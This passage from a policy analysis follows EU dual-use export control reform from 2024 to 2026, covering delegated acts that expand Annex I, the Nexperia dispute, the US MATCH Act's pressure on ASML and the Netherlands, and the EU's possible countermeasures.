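In the white paper's analysis, the Commission asked whether the EU needed a new legal provision for adopting common controls quickly, without going through the ordinary legislative procedure. This was the paper's boldest idea, but the Commission did not include it among its four proposals or take it further at that stage.

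### How governments and industry responded

The governments responded to the proposals on 30 May 2024 in the Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on the White Paper on Export Controls* (2024), "without necessarily agreeing" with the analysis behind them.

| Proposal | Council's response in May 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Add blocked items to Annex I | Rejected ordinary legislation and asked for more analysis of a delegated act | Delegated acts adopted in 2025 and 2026 |
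| Create a senior political forum | Preferred its existing working party | High-level session of that working party held in 2025 |
| Share national lists before adoption | Accepted voluntary coordination | Non-binding Recommendation adopted in April 2025 |
| Evaluate the Dual-Use Regulation by early 2025 | Gave priority to applying the existing rules | Evaluation under way since June 2026 |

The governments were open to a longer common list but not to giving up control over decisions. They stressed that national controls "remain a Member State competence" and that coordination must not stop a government from acting on its own security concerns. Bromley and Brockmann likewise found that many member states oppose a bigger role for the Commission.

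Some politicians wanted the EU to go further. The Commission cited Laurence Boone, France's secretary of state for European affairs, who had said in March 2023 that the EU needed to complete its doctrine on which technologies it was willing to export, and to where. None of the four proposals dealt with where the EU should be willing to export technology.

The public consultation ran from February to April 2024 and drew only 23 replies, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026). More than 12,000 exporters were using general authorisations that year. The low number of replies may not mean a lack of interest, because a trade association can answer for hundreds of companies.

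One such association, DIGITALEUROPE (2024), supported a political forum as long as the private sector could take part. It also asked for clearer licensing criteria and for a single EU-wide list of excluded parties and countries, which companies could build into their automated checks. The Commission had not proposed such a list, which would resemble the American Entity List.

### Adding the blocked items to Annex I

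The Commission had offered two ways to add items that Russia was blocking. The Parliament and the Council could amend Annex I through ordinary legislation. Alternatively, the Commission could adopt a delegated act under Article 17 of the Dual-Use Regulation, but only if the member states confirmed that they had made international commitments to control the items. The Council called ordinary legislation "unsuitable", which left the delegated act.

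Article 17 lets the Commission amend Annex I in line with commitments that the member states "have accepted as members of the international non-proliferation regimes". Those commitments normally follow a decision by the regime concerned.

In 2025 the member states made the commitments without waiting for the regime. On 23 May they informed the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission sent the documents to the Parliament and the Council on 5 June and consulted national experts a week later. On 8 September it adopted *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003*, which also included the changes the regimes had agreed in 2024.

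The Parliament and the Council then had two months to object, and neither did. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 14 November 2025 and entered into force the next day.

The 27 member states took 16 months after the white paper to agree on their commitments. Turning those commitments into law, through the new licence requirement, took less than six months, which is quick by EU standards.

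### Did Article 17 allow it?

In 2024 the Council had doubts about this use of Article 17. It asked the Commission to analyse, with the member states, "the possibility" of using delegated acts this way. It noted in a footnote that the Commission currently used the article for controls agreed in the regimes or required by treaties.

The dispute is over what it means to accept a commitment "as members" of a regime. On a narrow reading, the regime has to adopt the control first. On a wider reading, a commitment by governments that belong to the regime is enough, even if another member stops the regime from adopting the control.

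The European Commission took the wider view in the memorandum, stating that its power covers certain commitments that member states have made as members of Wassenaar but that Wassenaar has not yet added to its list. It did not explain why. The wording of Article 17 supports this view to some extent, because it refers to commitments and does not mention entries on a regime's list.

The wider reading also has a weakness. Neither the regulation nor the memorandum specifies what the member states promised on 23 May, or to whom. If 27 governments can create an international commitment just by reporting one to the Commission, Article 17 hardly limits what the Commission can add. The Parliament and the Council gave the Commission this power to copy the regimes' decisions, but the Commission could then use it to build an independent EU control list.

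Some practitioners describe the new controls in those terms. Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* calls them "EU-only controls". Bollhalder's article for Swiss exporters, *EU-Dual-Use-Kontrollliste* (2026), describes similar additions in 2026 as the EU's own controls, which go beyond the regimes. These labels may mean only that the items are not on the regimes' lists. If they meant that the EU had acted without any international commitment, Article 17 would not cover the additions.

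Other countries' controls make the Commission's case more plausible. According to Mondaq, the United States had already adopted many of the same measures, and Pillsbury expected the United Kingdom to follow. The member states' commitments may therefore be part of a wider understanding among the Wassenaar participants that support these controls.

Cyprus is a smaller difficulty. It is not a member of Wassenaar, so it cannot accept controls as one. But ordinary Wassenaar updates have always bound Cypriot exporters too, so the problem predates 2025.

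The choice of procedure matters most to the Parliament, which can amend a bill but can only accept or reject a delegated act as a whole. Since the Parliament let this one pass, and the governments in the Council had made the commitments themselves, the institutions have little reason to challenge the regulation. An exporter that loses a sale could still raise the question in court.

The new route also relied on acceptance by all the member states. If the Commission needs the same acceptance each time, a single government can veto an addition, which would make the route about as demanding as sanctions, though diplomatically easier.

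### What the regulation added

Delegated Regulation 2025/2003 replaced the whole of Annex I. The additions that go beyond the regimes' lists form a new "500-series" of entries. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* lists the main changes, which fall into these groups:

- **Quantum technology:** quantum computers, along with cooling systems, amplifiers, electronic components and test equipment for them. Many quantum computers work only at temperatures close to absolute zero, so a buyer that wants to build its own also needs specialised refrigeration.
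- **Chipmaking:** equipment for lithography, for etching, and for depositing very thin layers of material, as well as scanning electron microscope equipment. The group also includes masks, which carry the chip pattern in an EUV machine, and pellicles.
- **Advanced computing:** high-performance chips such as field-programmable logic devices, whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure after manufacture.
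- **Other technologies:** coatings that withstand high temperatures, 3D printers for metal and the powders they use, and peptide synthesisers, which biotechnology companies use to build short chains of amino acids.

These headings are broader than the actual entries. A product needs a licence only if it meets the technical parameters in the entry, so "lithography equipment" does not cover every lithography machine.

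Several of the chipmaking items, including EUV pellicles and some deposition tools, resemble ones the Netherlands had controlled on its own since 2023. Dutch companies already needed a licence, so the EU listing changed little for them. But their competitors in member states without a national list now need a licence for any tool that meets the EU's description, whether or not an official has contacted them.

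The Netherlands revised its own list in the same month. A national entry is redundant once the item is in Annex I, so a national list is useful only for items the 27 governments have not agreed to control. The Netherlands still reported national controls on advanced chipmaking equipment in May 2026, so the common list had not replaced the Dutch one.

Member states still had their own control lists in July 2026, when the Commission published a new compilation of them, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). These national controls apply to exports to every destination outside the EU unless an entry states otherwise.

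### Why this is not a common China policy

An entry in Annex I obliges exporters to ask for permission. It does not tell the authorities how to answer, and it mentions no country. The Spanish quantum computer shows how much the regulation changed, assuming that the machine also meets the EU's description:

| Date of export to China | Directly from Spain | Through a dealer in Portugal |
|---|---|---|
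| Before Spain's 2023 list | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| Under Spain's list, until 14 November 2025 | Spanish licence | No licence needed, unless officials have contacted the dealer |
| Since 15 November 2025 | Spanish licence | Portuguese licence |

The dealer can no longer export the computer through Portugal unnoticed, and must now persuade the Portuguese authorities to approve the export. If Spain has already refused an essentially identical sale, the Portuguese authorities must consult Spain, but they can still approve the export.

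The regulation brings more European companies under controls like those of the United States. It does not guarantee that they will stop selling to China, because each national authority still decides for itself.

Some European companies are more worried about delays in selling to friendly countries. According to Ivezic's *Quantum Export Controls* (2026), the quantum industry group QuIC asked for faster licensing under the new controls in October 2026. Its requests included adding South Korea to EU001, the general authorisation that covers ten partners. QuIC gave no data on how long licences take, as Ivezic points out, so it is hard to tell how serious the delays are.

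### The 2026 update and the five-year limit

A year later, on 14 September 2026, the Commission adopted another update to Annex I, again combining decisions by the regimes with further commitments that member states had accepted within Wassenaar. The additions include equipment for making and inspecting EUV masks, machines that clean wafers one at a time, and some advanced computing chips, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

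The inclusion of advanced computing chips brings the EU's list closer to the subject of the American rule of October 2022.

In 2024 the Council spoke of adding items blocked in Wassenaar "temporarily", perhaps until its members could agree on them. The 2025 regulation sets no expiry date for its additions. After two updates in two years, adding items without Wassenaar's agreement is starting to look like the normal procedure.

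The Parliament and the Council granted the Commission the power to make these updates for five years from 9 September 2021. By December 2025 the Commission had used it to adopt seven delegated acts, according to its *Delegation of power to adopt delegated acts conferred on the Commission* (2026). Six of them updated the control list. The other, in May 2022, removed Russia from the destinations that exporters could supply under EU general authorisations.

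The Commission was supposed to report on its use of the power by December 2025, nine months before the five years ran out. It sent the report on 24 July 2026, less than seven weeks before the end. In it, the Commission asked for a "tacit extension" of another five years, which needs no vote and takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council opposes it.

The extension evidently went through, because the Commission adopted the 2026 update on 14 September, after the original period had ended, which it could not lawfully have done without an extension. The update appeared in the Official Journal on 19 November as Delegated Regulation 2026/2288, according to AEB's *Check your material master*. If the new period also lasts five years, the Commission can keep issuing updates by delegated regulation until September 2031.

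### The forum that already existed

The Commission wanted senior officials from the member states to meet with it, form common positions and prepare joint action abroad. The Council answered that it already had a forum for export control policy, its Working Party on Dual Use Goods. It encouraged the rotating presidency to hold occasional high-level meetings of that group.

A meeting on the white paper took place on the afternoon of 24 April 2025. Its provisional agenda, in the Council of the European Union's *Meeting of the Working Party on Dual Use Goods* (2025), had three substantive items: the white paper, the development of export controls "in the current geopolitical environment", and an assessment of the EU's own system. The working party held its regular meeting the next day.

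The ministers had asked for such meetings to be confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the officials agreed on a position towards Washington or Beijing. Companies had no seat, although DIGITALEUROPE had asked for one. The member states could talk at a senior level without creating a body that could bind them.

### Advance notice of national lists

The Commission had planned to adopt a Recommendation on national control lists before its term ended in 2024, but did not do so until April 2025. The Recommendation is not binding, and the Council had insisted that coordination remain voluntary.

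The white paper proposed that a government send its draft control list to the Commission and the other member states before adopting it. The other member states could comment if the list was likely to affect their own public security. The Commission could also give an opinion if the list might affect the security of several member states or the wider interests of the EU. The final version includes a voluntary coordination mechanism, which the Commission worked closely with the Council to develop, according to EU Reporter's *EU bolsters economic security with new recommendation on export controls* (2025).

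To support the Recommendation, the Commission extended the secure electronic system that licensing authorities already use. Governments can now use it to exchange information about their national lists and to notify the Commission when they apply another member state's list. If they use these functions, each government will have a better idea of what the others are planning and which of them have adopted its controls. Exporters will not see this information. The Recommendation cannot give a government powers it lacks under national law, or stop goods from leaving through another member state.

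The Recommendation would probably not have changed much in the Dutch case. By March 2023, when the Dutch government was explaining its planned controls to the rest of the EU, it had already finished its talks with Washington. The other governments would have needed notice before those talks to influence the result, but the white paper proposed notice only before a government adopts its list.

### The early evaluation that came late

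The Dual-Use Regulation requires the Commission to evaluate it between September 2026 and September 2028. In the white paper, the Commission proposed bringing the evaluation forward to the first quarter of 2025 because so much had changed since 2021. The Council only took note of the proposal, pointing out that some parts of the regulation were still untested or not yet in use. This was a reasonable objection to an early evaluation, but it also suited governments that did not want the Commission to propose new powers for itself.

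The Commission announced the start of the evaluation on 25 June 2026 in *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). The evaluation began less than three months before the period the regulation had already set. The public consultation ran from 23 July to 15 October.

According to Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation*, the Commission will evaluate whether the regulation has helped to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction and protect fundamental rights. It will also look at the burden on trade, fair competition between exporters, and the effects on innovation and international research.

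Some of these aims conflict. The Commission has said that changes may be needed to address new security threats and reduce companies' administrative burden, according to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026). A longer control list usually means more licence applications, unless the Commission also expands the general authorisations, as QuIC wants.

The Commission is also most likely to return to its idea of a faster procedure for common controls in the evaluation. A clear legal basis would settle the doubts about Article 17 and could let the EU add an item without the agreement of all 27 governments. But the Parliament and the Council would have to create that procedure through ordinary legislation, and the last full revision of the Dual-Use Regulation took about five years.

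## Can Washington compel Europe to match its China controls?

Washington can probably stop ASML from doing most of its business in China, because the company's machines depend on American parts and technology. Getting the Dutch government to write the same restrictions into Dutch law is harder. In early December 2026 Congress was close to passing the MATCH Act, which would try to do both by giving allied governments a deadline to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. A year earlier, an American rule on company ownership had contributed to a dispute over a Dutch chipmaker, and the dispute halted car production.

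### The affiliates rule and Nexperia

Until 29 September 2025, BIS treated the subsidiary of a company on the Entity List as a separate business, so an exporter could often supply the subsidiary without the licence it needed for the parent. The affiliates rule, which took effect that day, extended the restrictions to any company in which one or more listed organisations own a combined stake of at least 50%.

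If one listed company owns 30% of a German sensor maker and another owns 20%, American suppliers now need a licence to supply it, because the two together own half the firm, even though neither controls it. Stakes held through a chain of companies count too. If either owner sold a single share, the firm would no longer be automatically restricted, although BIS told exporters to treat a large minority stake as a warning sign.

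Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips such as diodes and transistors. A car contains hundreds of them. BIS had put Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, on the Entity List in December 2024. Nexperia was not listed, but the affiliates rule covered it because Wingtech owned all of it. A temporary licence gave many subsidiaries in allied countries until 28 November to adjust.

On 30 September the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law on the availability of goods to give himself a veto over Nexperia's major decisions. In the following days an Amsterdam court suspended the company's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, at the request of other Nexperia executives.

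Karremans said he feared Nexperia's technology and production would leave Europe, and denied acting under American pressure. But court papers showed that in June American officials had told Dutch diplomats that Zhang would almost certainly have to go if Nexperia wanted an exemption. The executives also accused Zhang of conflicts of interest, so the government might have intervened without the American rule. The rule made intervention more urgent, because Nexperia would soon lose access to American goods if Wingtech kept control of it.

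China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged about 70% of the company's chips. By the end of the month, Honda had halted a car plant in Mexico because it lacked parts that cost a few cents each.

The United States and China settled much of this without the Dutch. After Trump met Xi on 30 October, BIS suspended the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November, and China began to allow exports of Nexperia chips for civilian use. Karremans suspended his own order on 19 November. Washington had never formally asked the Netherlands to match the affiliates rule, but publishing it changed the position of a Dutch company and left the Dutch government to deal with the consequences.

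### What the MATCH Act would do

The MATCH Act is aimed at governments as well as companies. Members of both parties introduced it in April 2026. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), known as H.R. 8170, the timetable starts on the day the bill becomes law:

- American officials immediately open talks with "allied supplier countries", which are those that make the listed equipment or parts for it.
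- Within 60 days they send Congress a list of the equipment and the Chinese factories that the law covers.
- Within 150 days they certify that every allied supplier country has matched the American controls, or they name the countries that have not.
- For each country they name, they issue regulations that bring its equipment under American jurisdiction.

Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was already taking "concrete, verifiable steps" to align.

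The equipment list would include every immersion DUV machine "regardless of overlay", the accuracy measure used in the existing Dutch and American controls. It would also include certain etching and deposition tools, and officials could add any other tool that China does not produce in high volume at a comparable standard. American policy would be to refuse sales of this equipment to anyone in China. The main exception is for existing foreign-owned factories, such as Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an.

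A stricter rule would apply to "covered facilities". These include China's advanced chip factories, any plant connected with the chipmakers SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong or Huawei, and the plants of all Chinese toolmakers. The sponsors included toolmakers to stop China from building its own replacements with Western parts. Nobody could send these facilities any product within reach of US export rules. The bill counts a product as within reach if it has any controlled American content or contains a chip that officials can presume was made with American technology.

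The ban on servicing could have the quickest effect. The bill defines servicing to include repairs, calibration, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting, and BIS would refuse licences for all of these at covered facilities. A covered factory could keep the immersion machines it bought in 2023, but ASML could no longer help keep them running.

The bill gives officials two ways to enforce this against a country that does not align. They can claim jurisdiction over the finished machine, which mostly means withdrawing the exemption the Netherlands has had since December 2024. Or they can restrict the American parts inside it. For example, BIS could bar Cymer, in San Diego, from supplying light sources for any machine bound for China. The second method does not require a Dutch company to accept American jurisdiction, because Cymer is already subject to it.

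### Four versions of the bill

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), S. 4281, is more diplomatic in tone. It calls agreement with allies, including through "positive incentives", the most sustainable path, but specifies none. Officials would have to judge each country separately and, before extending American controls to one, certify that they had exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would harm national security. In other respects the Senate bill is just as strict, and it has no expiry date.

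The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) contains the biggest concessions. It would give allies more time and replace the flat refusal of sales with a presumption of denial, but it still appears to cover immersion machines of any accuracy. The bill's sponsor, Representative Baumgartner, offered the substitute for a committee session on 22 April. The committee advanced the bill that day, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*.

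Negotiators then worked on a further version for the annual defence bill. They had not published it by 4 December, so its details come from *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

| | House bill, 2 April | House substitute, 20 April | Senate bill, 13 April | Defence bill, as reported 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days | 150 days |
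| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days | 90 days | Not reported |
| Chinese companies named | 15 | None directly | 5 | Not reported |
| Equipment sales | Refusal | Presumption of denial | Refusal | Restricted |
| Servicing at covered facilities | Refusal | Licence required | Refusal | US permission required |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years | None | Not reported |

The change on servicing matters a great deal to ASML. A licence requirement lets BIS approve maintenance at a factory that makes chips for washing machines and refuse it at one that makes AI chips. But BIS could also refuse every application, so how much the concession helps ASML depends on BIS's licensing policy.

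If the president signed the bill on 20 December 2026, a 150-day period would end on 19 May 2027. The Dutch government could change its list of controlled machines by then. Restricting maintenance would be harder, because the EU's rules on technical assistance mainly cover weapons and military uses, and a commercial chip factory may involve neither. The government might need a new national law, which could easily take longer than five months.

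### An exemption in 2022, a deadline in 2026

Under the MATCH Act, as under the Russia exclusions list, governments that align their controls with those of the US keep the right to issue their own licences. But in 2022 BIS exempted the EU immediately, and European governments already wanted the controls on Russia. Under the MATCH Act they would start with an exemption but lose it unless they matched US controls on China, which they have so far declined to do.

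The MATCH Act would also set a higher standard. In 2022 BIS accepted "substantially similar" controls, but the Act requires the "same practical effect" in licensing decisions as well as in the list of goods. The Netherlands could keep its country-neutral list, but it would have to refuse nearly every application to export listed goods to China, giving up the case-by-case judgment that Schreinemacher promised parliament in 2023.

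Washington would also check how allies applied their controls. Under the House substitute, if American officials found that an ally had weakened its controls through its "licensing administration policies or practices", they would have to restore the American controls within 60 days. A Dutch official who approved a sale to Shanghai would know that the decision could end ASML's exemption.

### Why the sponsors want it

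The day before the House committee met, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China and co-sponsored the bill, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio about ASML's reported plan to begin shipping its NXT:1965i machine to China by the end of 2026. Moolenaar called this "a crucial loophole", according to his committee's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026). He wanted the Dutch to treat the machine at least as strictly as the more capable NXT:1980i at every Chinese factory.

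The loophole is presumably the overlay limit. The Dutch list only covers immersion machines with an overlay of 2.40 nanometres or less, so a slightly less accurate machine needs no Dutch licence. Moolenaar argued that the new machines would speed up China's production of AI chips. He also credited the first Trump administration's pressure over EUV with leaving China at least seven years behind the leading edge.

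The letter is good evidence that a limit based on accuracy encourages manufacturers to build products just outside it, as Nvidia did with the A800. It is weaker evidence for the whole bill, because the Dutch government could meet Moolenaar's minimum request by adding one entry to its list, without banning all immersion sales to China or refusing to service old machines.

The sponsors' broader answer is that licensing by factory does not work. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*, they say Chinese companies can buy equipment for an older plant and later move it to an advanced one. If so, a Dutch official who approves a sale for ordinary chips cannot know what the machine will make in three years. It matters how often this happens. Immersion machines are large and delicate, so a company that moved one would probably need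 ASML's engineers to get it working again, which would give ASML and the Dutch government a chance to notice.

Another argument for the bill addresses American toolmakers' old complaint about foreign competitors. *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from the Office of Rep. Goodlander, presents the bill as a way to level the playing field and the deadline as leverage in negotiations. Manufacturing Dive reported that Senator Andy Kim, a sponsor of the Senate version, likewise described it as a way to build a unified approach with allies through diplomacy.

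The House substitute makes the commercial motive explicit. Officials could not use the extra 60 days in a way that would "harm the technology leadership of United States companies" compared with companies from allied countries. Europeans who suspected in 2022 that American controls were partly about market share can now cite this clause as evidence.

Washington may not need a new law to act on servicing. In *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions*, Chiu (2026) argues that China's own immersion machines are not ready for production, that American and allied servicing of tools in China speeds up the development of those machines, and that the United States can respond under existing rules. The House substitute mentions one such rule, General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone to service an item under American jurisdiction if they know it has been involved in a violation.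 If BIS already has much of this power, the MATCH Act mainly adds an obligation to use it by a fixed date.

### What the Dutch object to

The Dutch government's main objection is that the decision belongs to the Netherlands. In November it called the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The objection is stronger than it would have been in 2019 because the Netherlands has since adopted its own list, and after cooperating this much, the government can fairly ask why it now needs a deadline.

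The sovereignty argument is about who should weigh the reasons for banning all sales of immersion lithography machines to China, not whether the machines are dangerous. Moolenaar's reasons for a ban would be just as good or bad if the Netherlands freely chose to impose one. The Dutch also have some reasons of their own to weigh.

Matching US controls could be costly for Europe. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, roughly all of ASML's expected business in China. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch minister for foreign trade, told parliament that ASML might be unable to do business there at all. That slightly overstates the risk if the final text keeps the exception for existing foreign-owned factories. ASML could also sell some of the machines elsewhere, but not the maintenance contracts for machines already in China.

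The other problem is overreach. Sjoerdsma argued that the bill would hurt chip industries beyond the Netherlands, and its text supports his argument. The bill's definition of "equipment" includes components, and the House substitute calls for officials to consider optics and lasers. The German companies Zeiss and Trumpf make these parts for ASML, so Germany would be an allied supplier country with its own deadline.

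The Dutch and the Commission offer to coordinate more closely as equals instead. The Netherlands joined a US-led chip pact in June 2026, apparently Pax Silica, while it was lobbying against the bill. Joining let it show that it was still willing to work with Washington on supply chains, even though it opposed the bill's method. But Pax Silica requires no export controls, so it gives the bill's sponsors nothing they are asking for. A Dutch offer to control the NXT:1965i would be more relevant to their demands.

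### From lobbying to a European front

In late June 2026, members of the Dutch cabinet went to Washington for the second time in a short period to discuss the bill. Sjoerdsma met the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, according to 24matins' *L’Europe conteste le nouveau tour de vis américain sur les puces* (2026). He seemed mainly irritated after his talks, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026).

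The lobbying did not stop the bill. In July lawmakers moved to put it into the annual defence bill along with two measures on AI chips, and China protested that the curbs threatened global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure inside it is much more likely to become law than one that needs its own vote. The House passed its version on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026), and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed its own version by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026).

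The Dutch became much more outspoken in November. Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the bill went "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He said the cabinet was working with Brussels and preparing for the bill to pass. If it did, the Dutch would ask the American administration "to not enforce it" (Stan 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*).

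That request may be more realistic than it sounds. The Trump administration declined to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but that was an agency regulation, and officials would have no general discretion to ignore a deadline set by an act of Congress. They would, however, decide whether Dutch controls had the "same practical effect", and an administration that wanted to avoid a fight could interpret that phrase loosely. The bill's supporters in Congress would object, and a later administration could interpret it differently.

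EU trade ministers discussed the bill in Brussels on 30 November. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch, and several ministers raised the bill with Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, who joined by video. These details are from *Les alliés européens s'opposent au projet de loi américain* (2026), in which Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, relays a report by Politico.

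Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, said afterwards that controls between allies must be "agreed not imposed", according to The Star's *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML’s China business* (2026). He added that Europe's controls were effective and that there was no leakage. He and Moolenaar may both be right about the facts. The Commission does not consider the sale of an unlisted machine a leak, because the sale is lawful, while Moolenaar objects to the machine's absence from the control list.

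European governments are more united than they were in January 2023, when the Netherlands negotiated with Washington alone. They are united against an American control, but they have not agreed on which machines China should be able to buy.

On 2 December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the restrictions "extremely unwise" as he stood beside Emmanuel Macron in Paris, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'* (2026). The next day Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the three measures to the defence bill. Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose consent the negotiators needed. By 5 December Jetten had announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). Neither chamber had yet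 voted on the final package.

The same package would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. This weakens the European complaint that Washington asks its allies to make sacrifices while American chipmakers regain their Chinese customers.

### Would the Anti-Coercion Instrument fit?

Brussels was weighing retaliation by the end of November, according to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026). Since December 2023, the EU has had a law for such cases, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which applies when a foreign country uses or threatens to use a measure affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular policy.

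The Commission first examines the case, normally within four months. If it finds coercion, it asks the Council to confirm the finding by qualified majority, which takes about eight to ten weeks. The EU then tries to negotiate. If that fails, the Commission can impose countermeasures under the supervision of a committee of member states. These can include tariffs, export limits, exclusion from public contracts, and restrictions on services, investment or intellectual property.

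The MATCH Act fits the definition of coercion unusually well. Coercion is often hard to prove because a government denies the link between its trade measure and the policy it dislikes. The bill would write that link into law by specifying the policy, the deadline and the penalty.

The United States would still have a defence. The EU has to consider whether the other country is acting on a legitimate, internationally recognised concern, and whether it first tried seriously and in good faith to settle the matter. Washington would cite Chinese military technology as the concern, and the months of talks that the bill requires as the attempt to settle. The EU would find it awkward to dismiss that concern, since the Dutch order of 2023 gives much the same reason for controlling the same kind of machine.

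Time is also a problem, because allies would have five months to align, while examination and a Council decision normally take about six. The Commission could begin earlier, since the instrument covers threats, and it is free to move faster. Even then, countermeasures would make the American rule more damaging to the United States but would not cancel it, and the EU would have to bear any American retaliation.

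### The blocking statute

The EU's blocking statute, Regulation 2271/96, is a more direct response to foreign laws that apply in Europe. The EU adopted it in 1996 to counter American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. It covers only the foreign laws listed in its annex, which has never included the ordinary American export regulations. The Commission could add the MATCH Act by a delegated act. In 2018 it took about two months to add the revived American sanctions on Iran.

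Once a law is in the annex, European companies are forbidden to comply with it, and courts in the EU are forbidden to enforce foreign judgments based on it. A company that suffers losses because of the law can sue to recover them from whoever caused them. If disobeying the law would seriously damage a company, it can ask the Commission for permission to comply.

The statute has had little success against a determined American administration. After 2018, large European companies such as Total left Iran rather than lose the American market. In a 2021 case between an Iranian bank and Deutsche Telekom's German subsidiary, the European Court of Justice held that the statute lets a company end a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests that the company did so to obey a law listed in the statute, the company has to prove otherwise.

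### ASML between two laws

Suppose the MATCH Act passes, the Netherlands does not align, and the EU adds the act to the blocking statute. In June 2027 an NXT:1980i in one of SMIC's older factories breaks down. BIS refuses a licence for the repair. ASML then has these choices:

| ASML's choice | American law | EU blocking statute |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs the machine | Violation | Lawful |
| Refuses and cites the American law | Lawful | Violation, unless the Commission gives permission |
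| Refuses and gives no reason | Lawful | Lawful, unless ASML really acted to obey the American law, which a court could ask it to disprove |

The American penalties are much worse. ASML's managers could face prison, and the House substitute would require BIS to send letters to the heads of equipment companies describing the penalties. BIS could also cut off American supplies. ASML cannot build its machines without Cymer, and the blocking statute does not protect Cymer's deliveries from San Diego. Fines under the statute vary by member state, and the Dutch government would be reluctant to punish the company it was trying to protect. ASML would therefore almost certainly leave the machine broken and ask the Commission for permission to do so.

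SMIC could then sue ASML in China, where ASML has offices and staff. Since 2021 China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law has let Chinese companies sue those who carry out foreign measures that discriminate against them. If the Netherlands aligned its controls with Washington's, ASML would avoid the conflict between American and European law, but SMIC could still sue. Beijing would also have a reason to retaliate against the Netherlands, as it did over Nexperia.
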